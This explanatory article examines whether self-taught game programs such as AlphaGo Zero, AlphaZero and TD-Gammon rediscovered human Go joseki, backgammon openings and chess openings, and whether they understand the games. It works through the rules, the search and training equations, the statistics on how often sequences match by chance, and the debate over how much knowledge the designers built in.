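# Self-taught Go programs: what they rediscovered, what they invented, and whether they understand the game

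## How is Go played, and how does a program teach itself to play it?

Self-taught Go programs learn the board game Go by playing against themselves. They start with the rules and random moves, and train on no human games. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program had discovered corner sequences that professional players use, and that it later preferred others that nobody had known.

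A person who has studied a corner sequence usually knows more than the order of the moves. They know roughly what each side gets out of it, and they can tell when a stone elsewhere on the board makes it a bad choice. When a program plays the same sequence without ever having seen a human play it, we can't tell from the program's strength or from a record of the game whether it has the concept behind the sequence or only a disposition to put stones on the right points.

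### Stones, liberties and eyes

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Black starts. A stone never moves, but it can be captured and removed. An empty point next to a stone along a grid line is a liberty of that stone. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain takes the whole chain off the board. A chain with one liberty left is "in atari", and its owner has one move to save it.

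Most versions of the rules also forbid a player to fill the last liberty of their own chain unless the move captures something. This leads to the most important idea in the game, which is that a group enclosing two separate empty points is safe from capture. Suppose White has filled every liberty around the outside of such a black group. White now needs both inner points, but a stone played on either one would have no liberty and capture nothing, so the move is illegal. Players call these inner spaces eyes, and the British Go Association's *How to Play* describes a group with two of them as permanently safe. Such a group is alive, and a surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Often one move decides whether a group lives. In one of the association's examples, Black secures two eyes by playing on a certain point, but if White plays there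 first, the group cannot avoid eventual capture. Players call such questions life and death.

Eyes follow from the rules on capture, but the rules don't mention them, so a beginner has to work them out or learn about them from someone. The same is true of most concepts that Go players have names for.

In some positions, called ko, the players could keep capturing a single stone from each other forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a move that recreates the earlier position, so the player who has just lost a stone must play elsewhere before recapturing. That player usually makes a threat too big for the opponent to ignore. Once the opponent has answered it, the board has changed and the recapture is legal. The outcome of a ko in one corner can therefore depend on threats in another.

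The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, which Silver and colleagues used for their matches, a player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy and one for every empty intersection they surround, which is called territory. White also receives 7.5 points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, and the half point prevents a draw.

Territory takes the fewest stones to surround in the corners, where two edges of the board already enclose part of it, so games tend to open there. Over time, players have settled on corner sequences, called joseki, that they regard as fair to both sides. Typically one player gets territory in the corner and the other gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, which is valuable only if that player makes use of it later.

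The 3-3 invasion is a good example. Players name corner points by their distance from the two edges, so the 4-4 point lies on the fourth line from both. If Black has a stone there, White can invade by playing on the 3-3 point, diagonally between that stone and the corner. Black blocks on one side, White slides along the edge on the other, and after a few more moves White has a small living group in the corner while Black has a wall outside. Whether this trade is good for White depends on how much the wall is worth.

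### A ladder, move by move

A ladder is a chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a stone far away. Columns run from A to T, left to right, leaving out I, and rows run from 1 to 19, bottom to top. In this example, Black has a stone on D4 and White has stones on C4, D3, D5 and E3, so the black stone has one liberty, E4.

1. Black extends to E4. The chain now has two liberties, E5 and F4.
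2. White plays F4, which leaves only E5.
3. Black extends to E5 and has E6 and F5.
4. White plays E6, which leaves F5.
5. Black extends to F5 and has G5 and F6.
6. White plays G5, which leaves F6.
7. Black extends to F6 and has F7 and G6.

After move 7, the position around the head of the chain is the same as after move 3, shifted one point up and one to the right, so the pattern repeats. Each black move brings the chain to two liberties, and White's reply reduces it to one. If the rest of the board is empty, the staircase continues to the opposite corner, where Black runs out of room at T18 and White captures thirty stones.

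If Black also has a stone on Q16, the 4-4 point of that opposite corner, before the chase begins, the first forty-four moves are the same. On the forty-fifth, Black extends to Q15 and the chain joins the extra stone, which gives it three liberties (Q17, R15 and R16). White can fill only one of them, so the chase ends, leaving White with a string of thinly connected stones that Black can attack two at a time. A single stone twelve lines away in each direction has turned starting the ladder from the right move into a disaster. People can foresee this fairly easily, since almost every move is forced and they need only follow the diagonal with their eyes.

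### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, together called θ. Its input, s, is the current position and the last few moves. It has two outputs. The policy p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Before training, the parameters are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

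The tree search looks ahead. For every move a that it considers in a position s, it stores three numbers: the prior P(s,a), which is the probability from the network's policy; the visit count N(s,a), which is how often the search has gone down that branch; and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions it has found there. One pass of the search, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows at each step the move with the highest sum

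Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves b in that position. The constant c_puct sets how strongly the search explores. U is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the move is visited more. The search is therefore guided mainly by the network's prior at first and by Q later, when it favors moves that have led to good positions.

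When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy provides the priors for the moves from that position, and the value is added to the average for each move along the path that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it by the rules. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also estimated positions with rollouts, which are fast games played out to the end, but Silver and colleagues dropped these. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

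The search then turns its visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, the most visited move's probability approaches 1.

In a position with only two moves worth considering, the network might give move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.1. While both averages are zero, the choice depends only on U, so the search begins with A. After nine visits to A, U has fallen to 0.27 · c_puct for A and is 0.30 · c_puct for B, so the tenth simulation tries B. If the positions after B turn out to be better, B's average rises and B receives more simulations. After all 1,600 simulations, the count might be 400 for A and 1,200 for B. With τ = 1, the search probabilities are then 400/1,600 = 0.25 and 1,200/1,600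 = 0.75. The network is trained to output these probabilities instead of its original 0.9 and 0.1.

B needs only a slightly higher average for this to happen. With the final counts, U is about 0.090 · c_puct for A and 0.003 · c_puct for B. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) sets c_puct to 1.1 for a later program, KataGo. At that setting, the two sums are equal when B's average is about 0.095 higher than A's. This is a difference of less than five percentage points in winning chance, because the averages are on a scale from −1 to +1.

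### Self-play and retraining

The program produces training data by playing both sides of a game, searching before every move. For the first 30 moves, it chooses moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, which varies the games. After that, it plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues also mixed random noise into the priors at the root of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search would occasionally try moves the network rates near zero. A game ends when both sides pass, when a side that is clearly lost resigns, or when it reaches 722 moves. The program then stores each position s with the search probabilities π and the game's result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.

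Training adjusts the parameters to make the network's outputs resemble those labels. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gave a position the value v = 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44; if the player won, it is 0.64. The second term compares the two sets of move probabilities. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds the products and reverses the sign. In the example of A and B, it is about 1.75 with the old priors and reaches its minimum, about 0.56, when the network outputs 0.25 and 0.75. In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all parameters, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 here and unrelated to c_puct. This term keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise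 its data.

After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55 per cent of them, it took over generating new games, 25,000 at a time. Then the cycle repeated. The method works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the policy would alone, which gives the network something better than itself to imitate, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero*, their account for general readers, that each round improves the system slightly.

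The rules determine the result z, and a search that uses the rules and the network produces π. The program gets no other instruction, apart from a few features of the board and its symmetries that the designers built in. The loss has no term for eyes or ladders, and none that rewards a move for looking human.

DeepMind ran this procedure twice. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The second used a network twice as deep, lasted about forty days and produced 29 million. For the larger version, Silver and colleagues measured how much its strength depends on search, using Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The raw network, which plays the move with the highest policy probability, was rated 3,055. That gap complicates the question about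 concepts, because a program could make the same move in a ladder whether its network identifies without search that the ladder works or its search plays the chase out step by step.

### Which programs learned from human games

Some versions of AlphaGo learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had separate policy and value networks. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it through self-play. The value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned in much the same way but had larger networks. AlphaGo Master, which won 60 out of 60 online games against leading professionals in January 2017, is easier to mistake for a self-taught program because it shares AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network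 design. But its network received handcrafted information about the position in addition to the stones, and its training started from human games, so human patterns in its play don't count as rediscoveries.

AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a version trained for forty days beat Master 89–11. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design only on human amateurs' games. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), also without human games.

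DeepMind never released these programs, so much of the later research relies on open replications. Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in October 2017, follows the AlphaGo Zero recipe almost exactly and used volunteers' computers to generate its self-play games. Facebook trained its replication, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. KataGo, Wu's program, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors. It also starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu gave it more help than AlphaGo Zero had. During training, KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point, and its inputs include some Go-specific facts, such as whether a ladder works. KataGo's skill with ladders is therefore weaker evidence of unaided discovery than the same skill in AlphaGo Zero or Leela Zero.

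## What did the self-taught programs rediscover, and what did they add?

The main evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero's first run, when it played 4.9 million games against itself in about 72 hours. Silver and colleagues counted how often certain corner sequences occurred in those games, treating rotated and mirrored versions as the same sequence.

### Corner sequences

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" gives a timeline of when five selected joseki, all common in professional play, first occurred in AlphaGo Zero's training. It calls them small avalanche, attach and draw back, knight's move pincer, 5-3 point press and pincer 3-3 point.

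Attach and draw back is the easiest to follow. In one common form, Black has a stone on C4, in the lower left corner, and White approaches it at E4. Black attaches underneath at E3, and White blocks at F3. Black draws back to D3, because a white stone there would leave E3 with a single liberty. White's stones on E4 and F3 touch only diagonally, and a black stone on F4 would separate them, so White fills that point. Black then extends up the left side to C7 and White extends along the bottom to K3, which leaves Black with the corner and White with a secure position on the lower side.

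A joseki's first occurrence is weak evidence that the program favoured it, because the run contained almost twenty million corners and the program chose its early moves partly at random. Silver and colleagues therefore also plotted how often each joseki occurred as training went on. The plots' scales reach about 0.4 per cent for the most common of the five and about 0.0025 per cent for the rarest. These numbers are low partly because a joseki is long and either player can leave it at any move.

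A second timeline shows which corner sequence, or joseki, AlphaGo Zero played most at different stages. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move, and at 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion. Professionals also play the 3-3 invasion, but AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer a previously unknown variation of it. Another sequence that was played most for a while is labeled "1-1 point", the very corner of the board, where a stone has only two liberties and people almost never start.

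"Preferred" here means played more often than any other single sequence. The scales for these sequences end at between 0.045 and 3.5 per cent, so even a preferred sequence was always a small minority of the play in the corners.

An earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, also played the 3-3 invasion. In April 2017, DeepMind (2017) named an early 3-3 invasion and a new variation of a sequence called the Magic Sword as the two most striking opening novelties in that program's recent games. Professionals were soon trying out the invasion. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can arrive at this invasion, and then at a new way of playing it, without starting from human games.

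Uberdude (2017), the username of a strong British amateur, described a different addition in the forum thread *AlphaGo Zero: Learning from scratch*. It begins with a black stone on a 4-4 point. White approaches it along one side, Black attacks the approaching stone from behind (a pincer), and White approaches again from the other side. Black then attaches to the outside of this second white stone. White usually enters the corner here, but in the new sequence White pushes out between the black stones. Over the next dozen moves, Black traps three white stones near the edge. Black gets a solid group that is almost certain to live, and White gets some moves on the outside that Black has to answer.

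Uberdude counted this sequence in eight of twenty published games between the forty-day AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and found no earlier example in a database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero trapped the stones every time and won seven of the eight games. We can learn little about the sequence from that record, because AlphaGo Zero won 89 of its 100 match games against Master, so seven wins out of eight is about what one would expect after any opening. Master also chose half of the moves, and its training had started from human games.

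Some of the additions are single moves. In 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, a Go player looks at a common opening position where people usually play a loose move at a distance from the enemy stones. AlphaGo Zero, playing White in two games against AlphaGo Lee, instead placed its stone directly against a black one. This gave White a group that was certain to live, but Black became stronger towards the centre.

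These examples don't show how much of the joseki literature the program covered. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reported that AlphaGo Zero had discovered the standard joseki taught to human players, but Silver and colleagues show five, and players have worked out far more. A joseki's absence from the games also doesn't mean that the program would handle it badly. Michael Redmond, a professional who studied 55 games that an older AlphaGo played against itself, suspected that people might still be better in a few heavily analysed joseki. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported that this was hard to tell because both copies of the program seemed to avoid those joseki.

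### From capturing stones to a half-point win

Silver and colleagues also published sample games from different stages of training. The following timeline of the three-day run is based on those games, the corner sequences and the match results.

| Hours of training | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 3 | In a sample game, both sides try greedily to capture stones, much as human beginners do |
| 10 | A weak corner move is its most frequent corner sequence |
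| 19 | A sample game shows the basics of life and death, territory and influence (the effect of a wall on the rest of the board) |
| Within 24 | It beats a player trained on human games |
| 36 | It is stronger than AlphaGo Lee |
| 47 | The 3-3 invasion is its most frequent corner sequence |
| 70 | A sample game has several battles and a complicated ko, and White wins by half a point |
| 72 | It beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |

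The program therefore still favoured a corner sequence that professionals knew when it was already stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It came to prefer the unknown variation later.

Silver and colleagues describe the whole development as progress towards a "sophisticated understanding of Go concepts". Their list includes the opening, tactics, life and death, ko, the endgame, races between two groups to capture each other, initiative, shape, influence and territory, "all discovered from first principles". People learn ladders early, and the researchers were surprised that the program understood them only much later in training.

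The evidence for this list is the games. Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo Fan had beaten, co-wrote the paper, so there is no reason to doubt that a good player would recognise these things in the moves. But people supply the labels. When a wall built early in a game turns out to be useful fifty moves later, a commentator will say that the program used influence, whether it has anything like that concept or has only learned which points tend to win.

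Other players saw a similar mixture of the familiar and the strange. In *Conversations with AlphaGo*, Okun and Jackson (2017), both of the American Go Association, wrote that the program's opening choices and endgame methods had "converged on ours", which they took as a sign that centuries of human play had not been entirely on the wrong track. They called some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". The article, written for the issue of *Nature* that carried the AlphaGo Zero paper, gives their impressions as experts and includes no counts.

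### The network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues tested a network trained to predict human amateurs' moves and their self-taught networks on a separate collection of professional games. They measured how often each network's most probable move matched the professional's and how well its value output predicted the winner.

| Network | Agreement with professionals' moves | Error in predicting the winner |
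|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, forty days (twice as deep) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted value and the result, divided by four. A network that rated every position as even would score 0.25. All three networks did better, but not by a wide margin.

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, which it had been trained to do. The player that combined this network with search was also stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training. Silver and colleagues inferred that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

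They worded this cautiously, and the figures give it only modest support. A program that played the same kind of Go as professionals but made fewer mistakes would also depart from their moves. The stronger self-taught network agreed with professionals slightly more often than the weaker one, but it was both larger and trained for longer, so we can't tell which made the difference. The 49 per cent agreement is also hard to interpret as a measure of shared knowledge. It is far above chance, since the board has 361 points, but many moves are nearly forced. For example, any competent player rescues a large chain in atari, whatever else they believe about the game.

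Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their own figures show it was worse than both self-taught networks. It may have done worse partly because they gave errors in predicting the winner only a hundredth of their usual weight when training on human games, to keep the network from memorising the results. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly test whether human games teach a network less about who is winning. It does show that how often a network matches human moves is a poor guide to its strength, and that a network can match nearly half of professionals' moves without having seen any.

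### Backgammon in the 1990s

A self-taught program had already overturned human opening theory in backgammon. In that game, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track. A lone checker can be hit and sent back to the start of the track, and several checkers together can block the opponent.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a network that learned the game by playing both sides, starting from random play. It estimates the expected outcome of a position and chooses the move that leads to the best estimate. In training it did this without any look-ahead search of the kind AlphaGo Zero uses. After each move, the program adjusts the network's weights w by

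w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k.

Here Y_t is the network's estimate at move t, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the adjustment. The difference in brackets is how much the estimate changed after one more move. If the position now looks better than it did, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the formula raises it. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives the direction of change in the weights that raises Y_k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction also applies to estimates from earlier in the game. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

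TD-Gammon's versions differed in how much human knowledge they had. In Tesauro's preliminary experiments, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. In the first few thousand games it learned to hit the opponent, to avoid leaving checkers exposed and to build new points (places held by at least two checkers), all of which human players are taught. After 200,000 games, the best of these networks had reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from the recorded games of experts. Tesauro also found orderly patterns in the self-taught network's weights, roughly corresponding to features that a programmer might have designed.

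From version 1.0 onwards, Tesauro gave TD-Gammon's networks Neurogammon's hand-made features in addition to the raw board, and they became much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

The famous change in the openings came from a version of TD-Gammon with hand-made features. For about thirty years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, which is called slotting. The opponent is likely to hit the checker, but if they miss, the player can quickly build a strong position. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon in which it was better to use the 1 to separate the two checkers at the back. A few top players tried this and had notable tournament successes. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from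 tournaments. He doesn't report on which opening rolls the program agreed with the experts, so we can't tell from his account how much of the old opening theory it confirmed.

TD-Gammon's analysis was a rollout, in which the program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. The program makes all the moves in these games, so its mistakes in judgement could affect the comparison too. The tournament results are a more independent check, though Tesauro gives no figures for them.

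Another rollout tested a play from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose the same moves for two of the 4s but used the other two to advance the back checkers. In its rollout, this play was better by nearly a tenth of a point. Experts had thought it was better for defence to leave the back checkers where they were, but Tesauro writes that many of them were revising their views.

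These cases are weaker evidence of unaided discovery than the raw-board experiments because the program was given hand-made features. Tesauro's examples are the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit, and the decision to slot depends largely on that probability. But the features didn't specify which opening to play, and the experts who preferred slotting also knew the odds.

Tesauro did not expect the method to carry over easily to Go or chess. The dice in backgammon take the program into a wide range of positions. Without them, he warned, a program playing itself might explore only a small part of the game and settle on a bad strategy that works well against itself. He suggested adding external randomness. AlphaGo Zero's training adds it through noise in the search and random choices in the first 30 moves.

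### Chess openings

DeepMind repeated the experiment in chess with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) analyzes the 12 openings that people play most, each of which occurs more than 100,000 times in an online database. It tracks the share of AlphaZero's self-play games in which each opening appeared over the course of training, and reports that the program discovered all 12 independently and played each one frequently.

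AlphaZero also played 100-game matches from each of these openings against Stockfish, a leading chess engine whose evaluation function people had designed by hand. These matches tested whether AlphaZero could handle a human opening as either side, which the opening's frequency in self-play would not show by itself. From the normal starting position, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

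The chess result is easier to achieve than the Go result, although it looks more complete because the researchers took the 12 openings from a popularity list and the program played all of them. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, against 361 for Black in Go, and chess players name very short sequences. The English Opening is a single pawn move. A program that tries every reasonable first move will play several named openings, even if none of its later moves match human play. A Go joseki of eight or ten moves is harder to match, because each of those moves had alternatives.

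### Have other Go programs repeated the finding?

The open replications confirm that the training method works outside DeepMind. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo reached a superhuman level after two weeks of training and beat professional players. Leela Zero also became very strong, but it was not a fully independent replication. Wu notes that at various points it trained on data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, which probably sped up its learning.

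These comparisons cover playing strength and training resources, but don't count corner sequences. AlphaZero also learned Go from scratch and beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but the opening analysis DeepMind published with that result covers only chess. The joseki timeline therefore comes from a single run, described by the people who built the program. A second run from different random parameters might produce the same five joseki and the same new variation, or other sequences that work equally well.

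## Why did programs without human games arrive at human patterns?

AlphaGo Zero's corner play looks like evidence that it learned something true about Go. The reasoning has three premises:

1. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy.
2. It still came to play sequences that people had already worked out.
3. The best explanation is that people and the program both responded to structure in the game itself.

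The conclusion is that AlphaGo Zero learned that structure, meaning facts that follow from the rules, whoever is playing. For example, nobody can capture a group with two eyes. Another such fact might be that a certain exchange in the corner leaves neither side worse off.

The programs' patterns could also match human ones for other reasons. The designers may have put human knowledge into the program through something other than game records. People who know many joseki may have noticed a few that the program played by chance. Or people and the program may learn in similar ways, and so form the same habits even where the game allows others.

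### What the designers built in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero uses. An item belongs on the list if someone would have to replace it before the program could learn a different game. There are four:

- **The rules.** The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to score finished games and to tell which moves are legal.
- **A scoring method for training.** People who score a game have to agree on which stones are dead. The self-play games use Tromp-Taylor scoring, which treats every stone still on the board as alive, so a computer can score any final position.
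- **The shape of the board.** The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image.
- **The symmetries.** The network also receives rotated and reflected positions, and the input always presents the board from the side of the player to move.

Nothing on this list is advice about which move to play. All previous programs had a rule against filling one's own eyes, but Silver and colleagues left out even that, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn from its own games that filling them is usually disastrous.

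The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the designers built in much more. He describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge and hardly any algorithm. Programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's tree search; the program didn't learn it through self-play. Its network also has convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point on the board, so the network doesn't have to learn a pattern separately for each place it can occur.

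The people who made these choices knew Go well. Ten of the seventeen authors had worked on the first AlphaGo paper, and another was Fan Hui. When DeepMind turned to chess, it dropped the rotations and reflections, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. Marcus counts that decision as human knowledge too.

Marcus mainly compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but had no built-in rules, symmetries or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed and didn't report it. He has no evidence for that, but his broader claim, that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the structure the Atari system lacked, is hard to dispute. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 Elo points when its network played without search.

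Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, took the opposite side in a 2017 debate with Marcus. Marcus had proposed ten elements that an AI system might need from the start, such as representations of objects and of causality. By Marcus's account, LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's most famous work was on convolution, a way of building prior knowledge into a network.

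One reply to Marcus, based on Silver and colleagues' criterion, is that search and convolution are not knowledge of Go, because AlphaZero also used them for chess and shogi. This seems right, but the program still didn't start from a blank slate, and "without Human Knowledge" in the paper's title is an overstatement.

But the argument from rediscovery can hold even if a program has some built-in structure, as long as that structure doesn't favour the particular moves that people play. Neither search nor convolution favours those moves. With different rules, the same search would find different moves. Convolution and the symmetries make any corner sequence, good or bad, easier to learn, because a lesson from one corner carries over to the other three. This helps explain why AlphaGo Zero learned corner patterns so quickly, but not why it learned the 3-3 invasion in particular.

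The built-in parts can still affect what a program learns easily. AlphaGo Zero's filters cover three points by three, so each layer spreads a stone's influence only one point further. A few layers are enough to cover a corner pattern, but the network needs many to relate a ladder to a stone on the far side of the board. This may be one reason AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late.

### How surprising is a matching sequence?

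Silver and colleagues picked the five joseki in their timeline because professionals play them. To see how easily such a match could arise by accident, suppose that a joseki has ten moves and that the player has five plausible choices at each one. The number of possible sequences is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625,

so a player who chose at random among the plausible moves would produce a given joseki about once in 9.8 million corners. AlphaGo Zero's first run contained 19.6 million corners. If play in every corner went on for ten moves, we would expect the joseki to turn up about twice by chance. The probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent.

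Nobody had to name the joseki in advance, either. If players had a catalogue of 1,000 ten-move joseki, about 860 would appear somewhere in the run under these assumptions, so it would be easy to find five for a timeline.

The result depends heavily on the length of the sequence. The five joseki in the timeline are between six and twelve moves long. With five choices per move, a six-move joseki would turn up about 1,250 times by chance, while a twelve-move joseki would probably not appear at all. The result also depends on the player considering only five moves. A completely random player chooses from more than 300 points and would almost never complete even a six-move joseki, so a program that has narrowed its choice to five sensible moves has already learned something about Go.

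The frequency of each joseki is a better test. By the same calculation, chance would produce a ten-move joseki in about 0.00001 per cent of corners. The frequency scale for the rarest of the five reaches 0.0025 per cent, about 240 times as high. But chance would produce a six-move joseki in 0.0064 per cent of corners, which is above the top of that scale. To judge each joseki, we would need a realistic estimate of how many choices the players had at each move, and Silver and colleagues don't provide one.

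The timeline of AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequences is more convincing because Silver and colleagues chose the sequences by how often the program played them, whether or not people knew them. The 3-3 invasion came top in a count that even the 1-1 point led for a while, and chance alone is unlikely to have put a professional joseki ahead of every other corner sequence. But the timeline shows only five of the sequences that came top, so we can't tell how often the program's favourite was one that people also play.

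The comparison with chance is clearer in chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracks the move probabilities of AlphaZero's raw network over a million training steps. In one position, White has opened with 1. e4, moving the king's pawn two squares. Black has 20 legal replies, and four of the standard ones are pawn moves to c5, c6, e5 and e6. Before training, the network gave these four a combined probability of 20 per cent, exactly their share of the legal moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, that probability rose to 80 per cent, an increase too large to be accidental.

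### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

Built-in knowledge and generous interpretation were both problems for an older program, AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets and none about numbers, and a few hundred rules of thumb for changing them and for judging which results were interesting. Lenat reported that it found the natural numbers, multiplication, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

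Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined these claims in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They objected that Lenat's descriptions didn't make clear how the program worked. Some of the rules he published used vague terms, such as "structurally similar", and he didn't explain how the program tested for them, so readers couldn't tell how much of the discovery happened in code he hadn't described. AM also gave priority to concepts that its user had recently mentioned, so a mathematician using it could steer it without meaning to.

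In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed part of AM's success to the way it stored concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. Many short Lisp programs happen to correspond to something in elementary mathematics, so even crude changes to them often produced a concept that a mathematician would recognise.

AlphaGo Zero is in a better position on most of these points. Its training ran without human intervention, and it improved by winning games, which doesn't depend on anyone finding the moves interesting. Other programmers have built very strong programs from the published description of its method. A 19-by-19 image also doesn't obviously contain the joseki already, in the way that short Lisp programs contained a good deal of arithmetic. But people still supplied the names. Silver and colleagues recognised the small avalanche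 because they already knew it, just as Lenat recognised primes in AM's output because he knew what primes were.

### Chess openings in human history and in four training runs

If the game itself explains the match, programs that start from different random parameters should end up playing similarly. If people and programs took the same route, they might simply learn alike. McGrath and colleagues investigated both points in chess.

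For the human side, they sampled a large database of games going back to one played in Valencia in 1475. They measured how widely players spread their choice of first move with the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of games that begin with a given move. If all 20 first moves are equally common, H is 4.32 bits. If everyone plays the same move, it is zero. Raising 2 to the power H gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same spread.

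| First moves by White | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

Chess players began with 1. e4 almost every time and took centuries to accept alternatives. AlphaZero began by trying every first move, including the worst, and gradually narrowed its choices. After about 25,000 training steps, it quickly adopted both 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two most traditional first moves. Because the routes were so different, a shared way of exploring the game is unlikely to explain the agreement.

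The final figures are not directly comparable. AlphaZero's training games included random noise and some randomly chosen moves, which kept a little probability on every first move, and the human database has only 135 games from before 1800. But the difference in direction is too large for either problem to account for.

The repeated runs agreed only in part. McGrath and colleagues compared four of them in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop to pressure a black knight. Black's two main replies are to move a pawn to a6, which challenges the bishop, or to bring out the second knight, which leads to the Berlin defence. The table gives the probability that each trained network assigned to these replies.

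| | Pawn to a6 | Berlin defence |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major theoretical difference between the two replies, although anyone who had seen only one of these runs would have thought that AlphaZero strongly preferred one. Which reply a network settles on seems to depend on its random start. Once it slightly favours one, the search visits that move more often, and training then strengthens the preference.

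Human opinion also changed. Players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, took it up at the highest level and it became fashionable. Two of the runs came to prefer the Berlin soon after they had mastered the basics. The other two ended up with the old human favourite, which is a reason not to call the preference for the Berlin an insight that took people centuries.

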